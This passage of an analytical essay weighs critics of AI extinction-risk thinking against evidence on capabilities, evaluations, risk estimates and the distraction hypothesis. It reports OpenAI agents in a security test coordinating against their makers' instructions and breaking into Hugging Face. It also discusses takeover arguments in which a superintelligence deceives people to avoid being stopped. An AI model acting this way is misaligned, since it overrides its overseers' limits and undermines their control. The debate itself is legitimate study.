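If Ord's figure for climate change is the chance that it causes extinction, as Brennan assumes, removing that risk would save an expected 8 million of the people now alive, or 10 trillion people if 10^16 future lives count. Longtermism can therefore make climate change matter more in absolute terms. But this reply leaves out that AI still ranks first, because Ord's figure for it is a hundred times higher, and that longtermism gives comparatively little weight to the floods and famines that humanity would survive. How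 much survivable suffering should count is a question of values, and facts about which danger is likelier to cause extinction can't settle it. Brennan later says that the dispute with Torres is entirely about what utopia should look like, which is a disagreement about values after all.

Brennan is more persuasive about tiny probabilities. Gebru recalled that more than a decade ago, someone who had been to an effective altruism conference told her that even a minuscule chance of a murderous superintelligence would make AI the most important problem, because so many future people were at stake. Brennan replies that people who devote their careers to AI risk generally expect powerful AI soon and do not think the danger is minuscule. Large funders in the movement also divide their money between helping present and future people.

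### What an idea's origins can show

A belief can have discreditable origins and still be true. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to expose racial bias in software. Huxley's views on eugenics likewise have no bearing on whether AGI could cause extinction. To show that the danger is small, a critic has to examine what AI systems can do, how people control them and whether those controls work.

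Gebru's own remarks show that people can reach the same conclusion in different ways. She said that Hinton and Bengio had not belonged to the TESCREAL movements, and she linked Bengio's change of mind to his conversations with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Even if she is right about Tegmark's influence, it does not show whether Bengio's reasons are good.

Origins are more useful for explaining a field's priorities. If a few rich donors with similar beliefs paid for much of the early research on AI extinction, the number of researchers working on the subject partly reflects the donors' interests and is not independent evidence of how serious the danger is. The same history could explain why a company that promised to benefit all of humanity never asked the workers who filtered its data what they needed. Researchers can test such claims against grant records, the membership of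 company boards and the content of research programmes.

Any such test must also consider commercial motives. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A company could want such systems for profit, without holding any theory of human evolution. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that talk of AGI makes its arrival look inevitable, because if one company does not build it another will, and that governments can use that apparent inevitability as an excuse for doing nothing. Ideology may explain why certain founders started early and why they describe their work as saving humanity, but profit and competition could keep the race going even if every founder lost those beliefs.

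### Testing a system with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres argue in their abstract that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. This engineering claim does not depend on the history of eugenics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, also want researchers to replace AGI with more specific goals.

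Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. Testers can take a random sample of the X-rays that hospitals produce and count the software's mistakes. If it gets 299 in a row right, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because software that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a run. The inference works only if the test cases resemble the cases the software will be used on. Testers can't draw a fair sample of the uses of a general chatbot, because people ask it for medical advice, computer code and help with a divorce, and will go on to ask for things that nobody has thought of yet.

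A defined task makes testing easier, but it does not make a product safe. OpenAI released a program to detect text written by ChatGPT and later withdrew it. Gebru said that people had used such detectors to falsely accuse students of cheating. But because the detector had one defined task, anyone with a set of student essays could check how often it was wrong.

Evaluators do test general models, and they can evidently learn a lot about a system that has no defined purpose. METR, a non-profit, gives models tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research.

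But the full title of that METR report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and some of the difficulties support Gebru and Torres. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of how long time horizons had taken to double since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes the change to a slightly different mix of task difficulty and concludes that evaluators need to define which range of tasks they want to measure. That is difficult for a general system, because it has no natural range of tasks.

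The tests also became too easy to measure the best models precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model had passed so many of the available tasks that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks, but a 50% success rate is far below what a hospital or a power station needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work.

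Results on work that needs judgement are weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared METR's benchmark with companies' internal figures for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from the benchmark were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times longer than Google's.

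Outsiders also depend on companies for access. METR spent October 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions partly on trust.

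A time horizon measures a model's capability, not its safety. Evaluators can test for particular dangers, such as whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, and a hospital can test a general model on its own X-rays before using it. To that extent, Gebru and Torres overstate their case. But they are right that no collection of such tests can show a system to be safe for every use, and a company that sells a product for every use implies that it is.

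This argument also helps people who put extinction first. If nobody can show that today's general models are safe, it will be even harder to show that a far more capable system could not escape human control. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build well-defined systems instead of AGI. People who want to ban superintelligence could accept that recommendation without accepting any of the paper's claims about eugenics.

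## What the evidence says about speculation and distraction

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna called the evidence for doom scenarios thin or nonexistent. In the scenario that most worries AI researchers, machines become extremely capable, act against their makers' intentions, and end up killing everyone. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI systems were highly capable and growing evidence that they behaved in unintended ways, but whether they would cause extinction was still a matter of judgement.

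### Capability and control

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

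Six weeks earlier, Gebru had defended the idea of the stochastic parrot in *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an interview with the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper). She said that companies had added a great deal to their language models without changing the underlying mechanism. She also said she gives no credence to what people from AI companies say, because researchers with a real finding should publish their data and code so others can check it. The Riemann proof meets much of that standard, since anyone can run the checker, and its correctness doesn't depend on whether Claude understands mathematics.

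AI can evidently help solve a famous problem when the proof checker Lean catches every mistake, but most work has no such safeguard, and there AI can still be dangerously unreliable. The interviewer raised American news reports about a military AI system that had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Officers were preparing to board the ship when one of them discovered that software had written the report about it and got it wrong. Gebru called this a perfect example of a stochastic parrot.

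In an August 2026 investigation, METR found that OpenAI agents in a July security test had coordinated with one another, against the company's intentions, and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Phillips notes that people had explicitly told the agents not to use the web. The incident shows that software did what its makers had forbidden, but it does not show a lasting drive for power or any intention to hurt people.

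### Estimates of extinction

Researchers who worry that AI could cause human extinction give very different estimates of the risk. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as giving a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) adds that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because people develop machines smarter than themselves.

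Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported the remark in *‘Sock puppets’* (November 2026). A takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, so his warning and Hubinger's estimate are about different events as well as different periods.

None of these people can calculate the risk of extinction from past cases. The July break-in is relevant evidence, but it can't settle the disagreement. Suppose two people agree that such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. If the first person put the risk at 2% before the incident, that estimate should rise to about 4%. If the second put it at 30%, it should rise to about 46%. The same evidence would widen the gap between them from 28 to about 42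 percentage points.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether people could stop a dangerous system in time. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the argument that humanity would have several chances to intervene. On this argument, people could decline to build a superintelligence, keep it away from weapons or switch it off, and it would depend on human workers for electricity and computer chips until the whole economy ran without them. They reply that such a machine could make money on financial markets and persuade or deceive people into helping it. Because a superintelligence is by definition better than people at persuasion, this reply shows why one would be hard to stop once it existed, but not whether anyone can build one.

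AI could also contribute to a disaster without acting against human instructions. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people could use it to make biological or chemical weapons. Gebru, in her example of the merchant ship, warned that everyone's life would be in danger if such a mistake led to war between two countries. If a false report from software started a nuclear war, a present harm, in the critics' sense, would have led to a global catastrophe.

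### The Nation's objection and Gebru's reply

In the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle criticised progressives who had dismissed the summer's reports as marketing. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all acknowledged further incidents, which made it harder to dismiss one break-in as a fluke. Futrelle also argued that even if no AI ever escaped control, people could do serious damage by directing similar groups of agents at government websites or water treatment plants. Futrelle called for fear and aggressive regulation.

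Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, who wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with earlier hacks. The figure shows how alarmed an informed observer was, but it isn't a measurement, because nobody knows what the rest would involve.

Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them, and that the models had done what they were trained to do. She said proper isolation would have kept them off the internet. She found it absurd to present this as a super-powerful AI running out of control, and said people should ask why the testers had not secured their own environment. In her view, companies can use the phrase "loss of control" to turn their own incompetence into a story about how powerful their products are.

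She is right that the company was responsible, but her explanation doesn't settle the worry about control. If a developer trains a model to exploit flaws and tells it to stay off the web, the model may follow its training instead of the instruction. Christiano fears a similar gap, because training rewards a model for high scores, which are not the same as doing what people want. Isolation also works mainly in the laboratory, since customers buy agents for tasks that need internet access, such as booking travel or repairing websites.

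Gebru also doubts METR's independence. She says that its funders include effective altruists such as Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, and that its staff move in the same social circles as the people they assess. She wants experienced cybersecurity specialists to examine the companies' practices instead. A shared outlook could affect how METR interprets an agent's behaviour, but OpenAI itself reported the break-in, so the basic facts do not depend on METR.

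Gebru and Futrelle agree more on policy than on the danger. Gebru called the White House agreement on voluntary standards a performance, and said people should fear the lack of real regulation, not a fictional existential risk. Futrelle fears both the lack of regulation and existential risk.

### Torres on superintelligence

Torres used to write about the AI apocalypse mainly as a dangerous belief. In the 2023 Truthdig essay *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres argued that people who expect AGI to kill everyone could justify almost anything to prevent it. The main example was Yudkowsky's call for a treaty that countries would enforce with military strikes, even at the risk of nuclear war.

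Torres also retold a thought experiment by the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, in which the CIA learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Using Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, that chance amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, far more than Germany's population of about 80 million. A president who acted on this calculation might order a nuclear attack on the whole country.

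Torres's writing from autumn 2026 pays more attention to what powerful people want from superintelligence. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) discusses a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that humanity should start its successor and then make way for it. Marcus called the post terrifying and said Torres had long warned of this. Torres calls this attitude "pro-extinctionism".

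Torres still distrusts the people who warn about AI. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) attributes the subject's sudden popularity to what looked like a coordinated effort by TESCREAL supporters to publicise Coxon's resignation.

The critics therefore differ in emphasis. Gebru told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist", which rejects the premise of the extinction debate. Torres treats the replacement of humanity as an ambition of some very rich people that others should oppose. The two positions are compatible, because one can oppose an ambition without expecting it to succeed. But Torres's objection gives people a reason to want superintelligence stopped, whereas Gebru would prefer that they not talk as if it were coming. She told The Paper that even the phrase "slow down AI" implies there is only one road, when small organisations could be building small models for particular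 tasks.

### How extinction headlines affect readers

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to AI extinction reduces attention to present harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Gebru made a similar complaint to The Paper, adding chatbots' effects on children to the harms she had listed in earlier years.

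Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses on record in advance.

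Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

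The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
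| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
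| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Five of the six results for immediate harm are increases, including the only one that is clearly statistically significant. The sixth, from the second experiment, is a fall of 0.42 points. The distraction hypothesis predicts a fall, and this one only narrowly misses statistical significance.

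The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall. Its estimate was +0.11 (uncorrected p = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. A drop of more than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale is therefore unlikely for people like those in the sample. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

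The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants read five headlines once, whereas people who follow the news may see hundreds over several years. The experiments also did not test which stories an editor drops, which bills a legislature has time for or which grants a foundation refuses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

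Warning of extinction also seems to be a poor way to get the public to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

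Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the danger of extinction is real and want the public to demand action on it, so a stronger result for extinction would have suited them better. But the method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-scoring theme may still have moved some people, and three better sentences about extinction might have scored higher. The test also came before the incidents and resignations of 2026. Still, jobs and children beat extinction so easily as themes that it is hard to argue extinction was distracting people from them.

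### Laws, research and company rules

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts policymakers. By their account, critics say this talk increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

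They found these claims "largely unsupported". ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and probably for much of the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also had great influence over policy, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

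These examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while people are talking about extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that talk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may be urgent for someone worried about bias but nearly useless to someone worried about a machine takeover. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

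The voluntary standards that executives signed at the White House fit the critics' account better. But as Futrelle notes, Republicans in Congress had already tried to outlaw state and local regulation of AI, so the companies might have got voluntary rules without mentioning extinction.

AI safety and AI ethics have grown into largely separate research fields. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community or the other. Only 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a single community rose to 90.7%.

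AI safety and AI ethics can be separate fields without one displacing the other. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics, a nearly even split. They classified papers by keyword, and by that measure about half of the authors with at least two papers had done some work in both fields. But because only a small group of researchers connects the fields, those deciding what counts as a safe system may rarely work with anyone who studies discrimination.

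*Whose Safety?* gives a clearer picture of growth, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences, sorted with the help of language models. Safety's share of these papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers overtook ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213. Ethics papers had also increased, from 318, and their overall share did not fall even though the yearly total of papers roughly tripled. At the general machine-learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appeared, the share of ethics papers did fall, to 4.2%. Safety may have displaced some ethics research there, but the counts alone can't show this.

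Most of the new safety research wasn't about extinction either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or keeping control of AI. Nearly three quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Yet just 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. Part of that gap exists because the study usually classified research on social bias as ethics.

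Evidence from company rules gives the critics more support. AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they name dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if a model reaches them. *Whose Safety?* reports that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discrimination. Under most of them, a model that helped someone make a virus could set off new safeguards, but one that systematically turned down Black applicants for housing would not. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, which sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

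A framework that omits discrimination doesn't prove that the company neglects it, because the company's other policies may address it and the law may forbid it. But the frameworks influence which tests companies build and what can delay a release. Some prominent people also openly defend ranking extinction above present harms. *Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

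### Steady concern and shifting priorities

Institutions can move resources away from present harms even when public concern about those harms stays the same. A survey respondent can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a regulator has to divide its inspectors between them. If a new law moves six of a regulator's ten inspectors from hiring software to tests for dangerous capabilities, four are left to check for discrimination.

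In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The researchers argue that officials and organised interests have more say over policy when the public cares little about an issue. A few donors, executives and advisers who put extinction first could then greatly affect budgets and rules without persuading many people, and voters may not notice the change.

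If the law instead pays for six new inspectors, the original ten can go on checking hiring software. Talk of extinction might even have helped win the extra money. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to track staff and budgets over time and check what the new work replaced, because counts of safety papers and surveys of worried readers don't measure this.
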